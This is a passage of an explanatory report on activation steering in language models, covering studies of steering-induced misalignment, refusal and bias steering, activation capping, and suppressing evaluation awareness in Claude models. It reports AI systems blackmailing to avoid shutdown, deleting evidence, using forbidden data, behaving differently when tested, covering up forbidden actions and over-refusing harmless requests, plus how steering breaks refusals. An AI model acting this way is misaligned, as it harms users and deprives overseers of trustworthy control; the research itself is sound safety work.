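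Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, testing about 30 candidate features for each. They asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each and counted answers that were both misaligned and coherent. Models fine-tuned on harmful examples gave such answers 17–35% of the time. A well-behaved version of Gemma 3 27B gave them 62% of the time when the researchers turned up a single feature associated with jailbreaks that demand an "evil" assistant, although the model sometimes added that its cruel plans were hypothetical. Turning down a feature associated with megalomaniacal declarations in misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B lowered the rate to about 1%.

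Only a fifth of the candidate features caused misalignment, and a feature that was good at causing it was not necessarily good at removing it. In three of the models, the candidates' highest misalignment rates averaged between 2% and 5%, while 50 randomly chosen features per model averaged 0.2% or less.

The choice of feature matters much more here than it does for refusals, where Korznikov and colleagues saw little difference between features and random directions. A harmful request already specifies what to write, so steering only has to stop the refusal. When the question is innocent, the malice has to come from the steering. A company that steers for an unrelated purpose is therefore more likely to weaken refusals by accident than to produce a malicious assistant.

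### From insecure code to other harms

Steering can also transfer emergent misalignment to a model that nobody has fine-tuned. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on insecure code and ran the same 6,000 programming requests through the original and fine-tuned models. They averaged the differences between the two models' activations and added the result to the original model at several layers. The table shows how often each version gave a coherent harmful answer to requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety test.

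| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Steering did more harm than the fine-tuning it came from in all six models. The steered answers were also more usable, because they included less of the irrelevant code that fine-tuned models often inserted. In Qwen3.5 27B, the harm extended to all 16 categories of request in StrongREJECT and a second test, including disinformation and economic harm. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects, but vectors from secure code did not, so the content of the training examples mattered.

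In a separate test of steering strength on Qwen3.5 27B, the rate of harmful answers was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. At 5, only 4 of the model's 313 answers were coherent enough to count, so the zero does not mean the model had become safe again.

Cao and colleagues measured answers to harmful requests, so their results show that a narrow vector can break refusals on many subjects, but not that it can cause misconduct that nobody asked for. They cite an experiment by Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) that comes closer to showing this, in which vectors for writing vulnerable code also led to harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

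### How artificial are the tests?

The blackmail scenario is contrived because it combines an imminent shutdown, a convenient secret and a deadline only minutes away, which few real assistants will ever face together. The LessWrong post that quotes the blackmail rates argues that models misbehave in such tests because no ethical option has any chance of working. It predicts that both the "desperate" reading and the blackmail rate would fall if the model could appeal to someone with real power to stop the replacement. Adding such a person to the scenario would be an easy way to test this.

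The coding transcripts from Mythos Preview are more realistic because the model had been doing actual work for Anthropic staff. But the researchers chose transcripts in which something had gone wrong and restarted them one step before the damage. The OpenAI questions also seemed likely to bring out bad behaviour. So none of the rates is an estimate of how often a steered model would misbehave in ordinary use.

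Models may also suspect that they are being tested, as Haiku 4.5 usually does in the blackmail scenario. This suspicion could make them behave better. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, some kinds of misconduct became moderately more common. Suspicion could also make models behave worse if they treat the scenario as fiction and play the part of a cornered AI.

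Either effect could distort the 22% blackmail rate in Sonnet. The scenarios were the same with and without steering, so neither explains the rise to 72% unless steering changed the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Raising the desperation feature in Haiku might have made it act on desperation, or it might have stopped Haiku from recognising the test, which it normally refuses to take part in. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by measuring evaluation awareness in both steered and unsteered runs.

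## Can steering make a model keep its rules, and at what cost?

Steering can also push a model towards the behaviour its developer wants. In the 2024 experiments, Claude 3 Sonnet falsely wrote that it had forgotten a word. A feature for internal conflicts had been active just before that claim. When the researchers clamped this feature to twice its maximum, Sonnet gave the word and wrote that it could not forget information. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

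The push was mild compared with most of the rule-breaking examples, which used five to twenty times the maximum. Searching by activity instead of by label also helped, because someone looking for an honesty control would be unlikely to think of inner conflict. But this was a single prompt, and the researchers did not report whether either feature made Sonnet more honest about anything else or how it affected ordinary answers. They wrote that their work did not show any feature to be useful for safety.

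### Amplifying refusals in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both the benefits and drawbacks of steering a model to refuse. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had extensive safety training, and trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on its sixth layer. To find refusal features without relying on labels, they gave the model one plainly harmful request, about making a petrol bomb, and recorded the features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal, of which there were fewer than 100. They then tested candidates by clamping them to 12 on a sample of 250 questions, and chose the feature that increased refusals most consistently.

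They tested this feature at two strengths and compared the results with those from the unsteered model and from a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. Two of the test sets, Wild Guard and XSTest, contain both harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmless ones sound dangerous, such as asking how to "kill" a Python process. The third test, Crescendo, is a jailbreak that works up to a harmful request over several messages.

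| Measure | No steering | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Attack success rate (Crescendo) | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
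| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At a steering strength of 10, the model refused 32 percentage points more of the harmful requests in Wild Guard, but also 35 points more of the harmless ones. At 12, the increases were 38 and 62 points. The feature therefore made the model more likely to refuse any request, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The system prompt also increased both kinds of refusal, by a smaller 11 and 12 points, and it caused more false refusals than steering did on XSTest.

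Against Crescendo, the system prompt and the stronger steering had similar average attack success rates, but they did better on different topics. The test covered five topics, including the petrol bomb that the researchers had used to find the feature. On that topic, steering at 12 cut the attack success rate from 88% to 45%, while the system prompt raised it to 97%. On malware, the system prompt cut the rate from 80% to 8%, while steering cut it to 40%. A feature found in a single refusal may work best on requests like the one that produced it. But five topics are too few to be sure, and steering also did better than the prompt on one of the other topics.

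The loss of ability is harder to explain than the false refusals. The steered model's 36% on MMLU is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers to the ability tests, so excessive caution was not the direct cause. On MMLU, the model began choosing option C far more often than the others. To see whether safety features were especially harmful, the researchers also amplified a feature for Western philosophy. This sometimes did more damage than amplifying the refusal feature, and one answer credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from this way of steering rather than from a conflict between safety and ability.

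O'Brien and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering raised refusals of harmful Wild Guard requests from 60% to 80% and lowered the MMLU score from 68% to 59%. They suggested that a larger dictionary might contain more precise features, but did not test this.

### Reducing social bias in Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested a different kind of rule, that a model should not rely on stereotypes. The researchers steered Sonnet with each of 29 features related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, Sonnet's scores on MMLU and a set of medical questions stayed close to normal, but outside that range they fell sharply. The researchers were surprised that the range was the same for all 29 features.

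To measure bias, they used BBQ, a set of questions that tests for nine kinds of stereotype. Two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, tended to lower the bias score in all nine categories. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, but the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. This did not make the answers less accurate, though the neutrality feature may have reduced accuracy slightly.

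Other features had side effects as large as their intended effects. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10%, perhaps because the model began to overemphasise gender. It also increased age bias by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on texts about age. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%.

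These side effects occurred at steering strengths that left general knowledge intact, so tests of knowledge alone would not have revealed them. The study did not test refusals, which steering for harmless purposes has weakened in other models. In a limited comparison, instructions in the prompt produced about the same mix of intended and unintended effects as feature steering. Anthropic concluded that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

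### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues also tested prompting and fine-tuning in AxBench, which scores how well a model works a concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. For prompting, a second language model wrote a prompt that required the concept, and the researchers placed it before the instruction. The table gives average scores out of 2 for the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

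| Method | 2 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Contrastive vectors | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.16 | 0.17 |

LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations, although Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning. ReFT-r1, their own method, trains a single steering vector on examples. Both did much better than vectors made by averaging or taken from an autoencoder, so changing activations can work, but success depends largely on whether the change was optimised for the task.

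Prompting worked much better in the larger model, while contrastive vectors and autoencoder features scored almost the same in both. Larger models are usually better at following instructions, which helps prompting but not a fixed push along one direction. Results from two small 2024 models are weak evidence of a trend, but they give no reason to expect steering to catch up with prompting in frontier models.

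Jørgensen and Hansen tested better-labelled features on the same benchmark. These closed most of the gap with prompting on the score for including the concept, but still scored lower overall, mainly because they made the answers less fluent and relevant. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage" that is more useful in research than in a finished product. They also consider the comparison somewhat unfair because developers train models to follow prompts, though for a company choosing between the two, that training is a reason to use prompts.

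A more detailed test of one concept had a similar result. It repeated the bridge demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B with an Eiffel Tower feature and used AxBench's three scores. Across 400 instructions, a system prompt to always mention the tower averaged 1.67, and steering at its best strength averaged 0.44. The steered model mostly followed the instructions, scoring 1.35, but its fluency was 0.78 against the prompted model's 1.55, partly because it repeated itself. Clamping the feature instead of adding it made the model mention the tower more, and a penalty on repeated words improved fluency. Steering eight tower features in four layers was only slightly better than steering one.

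Steering also did worse than prompting when a tool chose the features automatically. A user types a goal such as "be funny" into Goodfire's Auto Steer, which writes contrasting examples, finds features that distinguish them and sets each feature's strength. A small test in early 2025 tried ten such goals, with 30 prompts each, on two Llama models. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for the intended behaviour and for coherence. Adding the goal to the prompt generally changed behaviour at least as much as Auto Steer did, without lowering coherence. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points, and a story steered towards creativity was filled with the word "ideas". Combining the two methods changed behaviour most, but lowered coherence about as much as Auto Steer alone.

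These comparisons measure topics and styles, which are easy to describe in a prompt, but none tests whether a model keeps a rule when a user tries to make it break that rule. The Phi-3 Mini study comes closer to testing this. In that study, the system prompt worked less well than steering against single harmful requests but about as well against Crescendo.

### Choosing features by their results

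*CorrSteer* (2025) suggests that much of the damage seen in Phi-3 Mini is avoidable. The method starts with tasks whose outcomes are known, such as questions with right answers or harmful requests that the model should refuse. It measures how well each feature's highest activity while the model writes correlates with the answer's success. It then adds the directions of the best features at the chosen layers, each at a strength equal to the feature's average activity in successful answers. This keeps the strength within the feature's natural range, unlike most of the values in the Sonnet experiments. The method steers only the tokens that the model writes, not the user's prompt. Because correlation alone doesn't show that a feature helps, *CorrSteer* also tests the selected features by steering and keeps only those that improve results.

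Steering Gemma 2 2B with selected features raised its MMLU score from 52.2% to 55.5%, almost as much as fine-tuning, which reached 55.8%. Steering changed 879 answers, of which 21% (fewer than 200) became wrong, while fine-tuning changed 2,724, of which 41% (roughly 1,100) became wrong. Steering with randomly chosen features reduced the score to about 6%, so the gain depended on which features were selected.

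The method was less successful at improving refusals. At the default strength, Gemma refused 60.4% of harmful requests, up from 46.4%, and its MMLU score fell by only 0.2 points. But the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 2.4% to 21.9%. As in Phi-3 Mini, false refusals increased more than proper ones. Better selection seems to prevent lost ability more readily than it prevents excessive caution.

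Doubling the vector's default strength also cut refusals of harmful requests to 7.5%, far below the unsteered level, as the model's answers became incoherent.

Steering also depends on what the model has already learned in training. Llama 3.1 8B without safety training refused 0.7% of harmful requests, and *CorrSteer* raised this to 17.9%. Some of these refusals were strange, such as a reply that the model did not know because it was not a nuclear physicist. Pretraining had apparently taught the model to express doubt, which steering could amplify, but not to refuse consistently.

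### Steering only when it is needed

One remedy is to avoid steering the model on ordinary requests, such as for a recipe, where extra refusals aren't needed. O'Brien and colleagues propose conditional steering, in which a separate classifier checks each request and switches the refusal feature on only when necessary.

Their Wild Guard figures allow a rough estimate of the possible gain. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and the feature is set to 10 only for flagged requests. If the flagged requests are typical of their kind, the model would refuse 0.9 × 90.7 + 0.1 × 58.3 = 87% of harmful requests and 0.05 × 40.6 + 0.95 × 6.0 = 8% of harmless ones. Steering on every request gives 91% and 41%. Real results would probably be worse, because the harmless requests a classifier flags are likely to be those that sound most dangerous.

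The improvement comes entirely from the classifier, and a company with a good classifier could block the requests it flags. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest using steering for borderline requests, where the classifier is uncertain and blocking would be too crude.

Steering vectors can be used to help determine when to steer, because they are better at detecting concepts than at producing them. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method recognises texts that contain a concept. Contrastive vectors, which had done badly at steering, scored 0.942 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), slightly above the 0.929 achieved by asking a language model.

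Activation capping combines detection and steering in one step. Lu and colleagues developed it to stop models from drifting away from the assistant persona. It measures how far the activation h lies along the Assistant Axis v, a direction of length 1, and raises this reading if it is below a threshold τ:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the reading is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes, so despite its name, the method sets a floor on the reading, not a ceiling. In the earlier toy example, the activation was (2, 1, 0). If the axis is (0, 0.6, 0.8), the reading is 0.6. With a threshold of 2, the minimum is −1.4, and the formula adds 1.4 times the axis to give (2, 1.84, 1.12), which has a reading of exactly 2. An activation with a reading of 3 would stay the same.

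Lu and colleagues set the threshold using 912,000 answers that their models had given as themselves or in character. They got the best balance between safety and ability at the 25th percentile, the value that a quarter of the readings fall below. That value was also close to the average reading for the ordinary assistant. Capping was useful only when it covered several layers, so they applied it to eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

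The safety test used 1,100 jailbreaks, each pairing a harmful question with a prompt telling the model to play a character likely to answer it. Without capping, they succeeded 65–89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is a much better trade-off than in Phi-3 Mini. However, a 60% reduction would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks working. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold using the same tests they used to report the result.

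They then replayed whole conversations with the same user messages. In one, Qwen had told a user with growing delusions about AI consciousness that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it gave more measured answers and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In the conversation where Llama had encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, the capped model recognised signs of serious distress and suggested that the user connect with other people. The researchers do not claim that these answers were ideal.

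Capping limits how far a model moves from its assistant persona, not how harmful its answers are. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, although playing a demon led to more harmful answers. A cap might therefore also interfere with harmless fiction and role-play, which none of the four ability tests measures. The researchers also did not test frontier models or models that reason at length before answering.

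### A cap set in English

Differences between languages are another problem for capping. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured the Assistant Axis again in Qwen 3 32B, this time in 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web.

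They then compared the model's ordinary answers in each language with the threshold that Lu and colleagues had set in English. Only the English answers were above it on average. The cap is meant to act only when needed, but in the other 30 languages it would act nearly all the time, even when the model was behaving normally. It would steer the model most strongly in the languages with the least text.

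Ordinary steering along the axis transferred better. Yoo and colleagues tested nine languages with a jailbreak that tells the model to play a harmful character, followed by one of 315 harmful requests. Steering towards the assistant reduced the rate of clear, useful help with these requests from 51.1% to 22.9%. An axis measured in the user's own language was only slightly better than the English one, and its advantage was clear at just one steering strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points. A company could therefore probably use one axis for many languages, but would have to set the threshold separately for each.

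### Steering during training

The methods above change every answer, or at least check every activation, for as long as the model is in use. With persona vectors, developers can intervene during training instead. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) cites sudden changes of character as its motivation, such as in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot called itself Sydney, declared love for users and threatened blackmail.

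A persona vector is a contrastive vector for a trait such as malice or sycophancy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The method uses the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Developers can monitor the trait by measuring activations along the vector, or subtract the vector to suppress the trait if fine-tuning has introduced it.

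In the third use, developers add the vector for the bad trait while they fine-tune the model. Suppose that fitting a set of flawed training examples requires a reading of 4 along the vector for malice, and that the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until they produced the 4. If steering already supplies it, fine-tuning changes the weights little in that direction. When the developers remove the vector after training, the reading drops back towards 0.

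A summary of *Persona vectors* on the forum LessWrong compares steering a model during training to a vaccine. It reports that the method preserved good behaviour when the training data would otherwise have given the model bad traits, with little or no loss on MMLU. The finished model runs without steering, so users don't get the awkward text that constant steering can produce. The method works only for traits developers have thought of and can measure, and it does nothing to stop jailbreaks that users try later.

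### When an instruction is not enough

Instructions work better than feature steering for choosing a topic, tone or format. In every comparison above that scored both methods on such tasks, prompting did at least as well as steering and damaged the text less. Prompting also doesn't require access to activations, a search for features or tuning of strengths. Combining the two can produce a stronger effect than either alone, but this makes sense only if the extra strength matters more than the loss of coherence.

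Whether to steer a model to refuse more depends on how serious harmful answers and needless refusals would be. Steering the feature in Phi-3 Mini stopped many single harmful requests that the system prompt failed to stop. That might justify using it in a service where almost any refusal is acceptable, but a general assistant that refused 41% of harmless requests from Wild Guard would be of little use to most people. Further training may make a model safer with less loss of usefulness. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to stop partway through harmful answers, several attacks became much less effective, and the model's answers to ordinary requests were almost as good as before. The two studies used different models and attacks, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

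The case for steering is stronger when the conversation works against the system prompt. A user can contradict the prompt or tell the model to play someone else. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models paid less attention to the system prompt as a conversation went on, and soon stopped playing the character it had assigned. A cap on the activations doesn't weaken in this way, and it can respond to drift that neither the user nor the developer has noticed. Steering may also help when nobody knows what to write in the prompt, as with the conflict feature in Sonnet, or when a developer wants to keep bad training data from changing the model's character.

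The evidence for this advantage is still indirect. Lu and colleagues' main results compare capped models with uncapped ones, not with models instructed to remain an assistant whatever the user says. A fair test would run the same jailbreaks and long conversations with a carefully written system prompt, with the cap, and with both. It would also include fiction and several languages among the ordinary tasks.

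## What do AI companies use steering for, and who else can do it?

AI companies have published much more about steering models in safety tests than about steering them for customers. Nobody depends on a model's answers in a test, so clumsy text does less harm there than in a product. Steering can also weaken a model's suspicion that it is being tested, which researchers can't do reliably by telling the model that the situation is real.

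### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model, Anthropic ran it through 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence from an audit. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so it might have behaved well because it suspected one.

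The researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent the suspicion. They found the first four by comparing the finished model with an early training snapshot and looking for autoencoder features that had become more active on tests of misconduct. These features had labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". They found six more in other ways, for instance by checking which features were active when the model mentioned being tested. One of these was labelled "living in a simulation or dream". The last four were contrastive vectors, each made from a single pair of prompts. For one, they subtracted the activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from those at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario".

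They then subtracted one vector v at a time from the activation x at every token:

x′ = x − αv

They chose the strength α by trial and error to get the largest effect that left the text coherent, and they excluded garbled answers. Unlike ablation, subtracting a vector can push a reading below zero, so subtracting the vector for fiction may push the model towards treating the scenario as real, as well as removing its doubts.

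Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. Subtracting some of them also led to misconduct, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. For most of the vectors, the rate was 1–5% or zero.

The researchers also steered with ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the ten chosen ones. The random features reduced talk of tests by less and never led to misconduct. This control matters because random directions can break refusals in other models. The result makes it unlikely that any push of that size would have had the same effect. It is weaker evidence about the contrastive vectors, because their lengths varied and the random features did not match them.

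In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 worked for a company and had been passing the company's techniques to students. A compliance scan was about to reveal this, but a maintenance window would let the model delete the relevant files without leaving a record. Without steering, it refused emphatically and never mentioned a test. When the researchers subtracted a vector for being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that an unstated suspicion of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual for misconduct in such scenarios. Anthropic acknowledged that steering might simply have damaged the model's reasoning.

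### Did misconduct rise from 0% to 8%?

Other writers often describe this result as a rise from 0% to 8%. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that subtracting an evaluation-awareness vector revealed misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of that post, calls 8% the more realistic rate.

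Both numbers are in the system card, but the second is close to the highest result from 14 vectors on one set of scenarios, and there is no particular reason to think the vector with the largest effect best represents the model in ordinary use. The scenarios were also built to tempt the model, so 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves with customers. The 0% is also imprecise, because a model that misbehaved in 3% of such scenarios would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 of them without misbehaving.

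The effect also depended on the test. The table gives the results for three sets of scenarios.

| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misconduct, unsteered | Misconduct with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the sabotage test, a few percent means one or a few of the 50 prompts. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the invented temptations and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios, so Sonnet 4.5 did better even when steering suppressed its suspicion that it was being tested. An early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was much more sensitive to steering, and some vectors raised its misconduct on the temptations above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained part of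 the improvement during training, and that the model had also become better behaved in ways unrelated to that awareness.

The researchers repeated the experiment in longer conversations, where another AI model played the people and systems around Sonnet 4.5. In one, Sonnet 4.5 had to train a content filter and had access to real user data marked "do not use". Normally it left the data out. When the researchers turned down the feature for fake or suspicious content, it used the data and wrote that doing so broke the policy. In these conversations, the model mostly misbehaved by going along with a harmful instruction or a leading situation, and it did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own.

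The experiments don't establish Nanda and colleagues' further claim that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass the test. Anthropic pointed out that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, without any plan to deceive. Alternatively, a vector might combine the idea of a test with the idea of behaving well, so that subtracting it weakens both. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it less likely, because neither the contrasting prompts nor the features' labels concerned good or bad conduct.

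Observations without steering weakly support the suppression account. The researchers ran the early snapshot ten times on each of the 100 temptations and recorded the activity of the four features that had grown during training. Among answers that didn't mention a test, this activity predicted good or bad behaviour slightly better than chance. If these features were the main reason for good behaviour, they should have predicted it much better.

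### A model with a known difference between test and deployment

Nobody knows exactly how Sonnet 4.5 would have acted if it had believed the scenarios were real, so researchers can't check whether steering revealed its true behaviour. Hua, Qin and colleagues avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, by training a model whose behaviour in deployment they knew.

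The researchers trained an existing open model on documents about itself. According to these documents, the model used type hints when it was being tested but not in deployment, and a particular cue always meant a test. Type hints are notes in Python code that show what kind of data each variable holds. They then trained the model further on its own answers to strengthen the habit in tests. The finished model wrote type hints more often when it had reason to think it was being tested.

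Steering the model towards deployment made it write code as it would for a real user, even when the cue was present. Hua and colleagues made the steering vector from the original model, before any of this training, so it had to act through the model's general idea of being tested rather than by containing the type-hint habit. This is the strongest evidence that steering can reveal behaviour a model shows only outside tests. However, the habit was harmless, and the researchers had trained it into the model. A model that learned during ordinary training to behave differently when tested might store the difference in another form.

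### Steering and monitoring in 2026

Anthropic continued this work in later system cards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes the experiments with emotion vectors and another test in which suppressing evaluation awareness made some misconduct more common. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 also describes examining the model's internals for signs of concerning behaviour.

Much of this work only reads activations. According to *Section 4b*, one of a set of published notes on the card, an automated system sampled transcripts during the later stages of Mythos Preview's training. It flagged those with unusually high readings on autoencoder features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. This monitoring finds episodes worth investigating, and steering can then test whether a feature with a high reading helped cause the behaviour.

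*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that Anthropic used when auditing Claude Opus 4.6. In a natural language autoencoder, one language model turns an activation into a short written explanation, and another rebuilds the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. In the audit, the explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so.

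The explanations can contain false details, so the researchers checked them with other methods, including steering. In one example, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation at the end of that line suggested that the model already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation so that it described a poem about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version and called the difference between the two Δ. They then steered at that single token:

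h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Dividing Δ by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes the push a fixed fraction α of the activation's length. At a high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The result is good evidence that the plan affected the poem, but it also shows that steering is still crude in a frontier model, even when the target is a single word.

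In a simple artificial setting, the same method changed which answers Opus 4.6 expected to earn a reward. This result is closer to what an auditor needs to know, because a model that behaves well only when it expects a reward may behave differently in deployment.

Later models make such tools more necessary. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 recognised tests and reasoned about being graded at significant rates, sometimes without saying so in its output. Analyses of its internals also indicated that it represented some reckless actions as wrong while carrying them out.

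### New priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Evaluation awareness also helped change what interpretability researchers work on. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team at DeepMind had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI. Their opening example was the steering of Sonnet 4.5, where an incomplete understanding of the model had been enough to improve a safety test.

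They judge progress by proxy tasks, whose measurable results stand in for the real goal, partly because of their experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, mostly trying to rebuild activations more accurately with fewer active features, but later found it hard to say what a better score meant. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

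Nanda and colleagues list steering among the simple methods to try first in this programme, alongside prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning. They recommend more complex methods only after these have failed. Steering is also unnecessary if a prompt solves the problem.

One reader objected to the change, arguing that important discoveries often come from curiosity and that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would prove useful. Another answered that most progress comes from modest improvements. The disagreement matters for steering because choosing the right vector is still largely trial and error, and a deeper theory of how models represent concepts might change that.

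A year later, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had similarly moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that people may soon learn less from reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic also needed to explain real incidents, including cases where its models had attacked outside systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

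The team's main practical aims are to detect misconduct that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Steering is better suited to finding causes than to detecting misconduct, because it can test a suspected cause.

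Companies have a practical reason to deploy monitors before steering. When a monitor misclassifies an activation, it raises a false alarm or misses a problem, but the model's answer stays the same. A badly chosen steering vector changes the model's answers and can unintentionally weaken its refusals.

### Steering as a product

Golden Gate Claude, a one-day demonstration, is the clearest case of an AI company steering a model that the public could use. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments took place in testing, so they don't show whether Anthropic or any other company steers the models it sells. A company could steer a commercial chatbot without its users seeing any change except in the answers.

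Goodfire offered steering to other developers. In November 2024, its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* presented steering as an addition to prompting for cases where rewriting the prompt no longer helped. The company compared steering to fine-tuning without data or code, but recommended fine-tuning for teaching a model new facts.

Goodfire suggested mostly commercial uses. A developer could shorten answers by degrees instead of asking for "concise" ones, or adjust the style for ten groups of customers without maintaining ten prompts. Users might get sliders for their own preferences. Steering could also depend on the conversation. For example, a customer service model could offer larger discounts when it detected that a customer was angry. Goodfire also proposed making models engage in ways they previously would not. As a demonstration, it steered a Llama model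 to discuss consciousness at length, which the ordinary model did not do.

By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated the interface and API for its autoencoder demo. It gave no reason in its notice, so the closure is weak evidence about whether customers found steering useful. It is consistent, though, with feature steering's poor results compared with prompting.

Goodfire has since helped developers examine and correct their models. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models along with the data and methods behind them, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. Developers who can remove the cause of a behaviour during training have less need to counteract that behaviour with steering every time the model runs.

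### Who can reach the activations

Whoever runs a model can steer it. A closed model such as Claude runs on the company's servers, and users only send it inputs such as text and receive its outputs. They can try to influence the model's activations through what they write, as jailbreaks do, but they can't add a steering vector to them. Neither can businesses that build products on the model, unless the company offers steering as a service.

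Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented hardware. Their software then carries out every step of the computation, so it can record an activation, change it and pass it on. This is why most of the independent experiments on steering used Llama, Gemma or Qwen.

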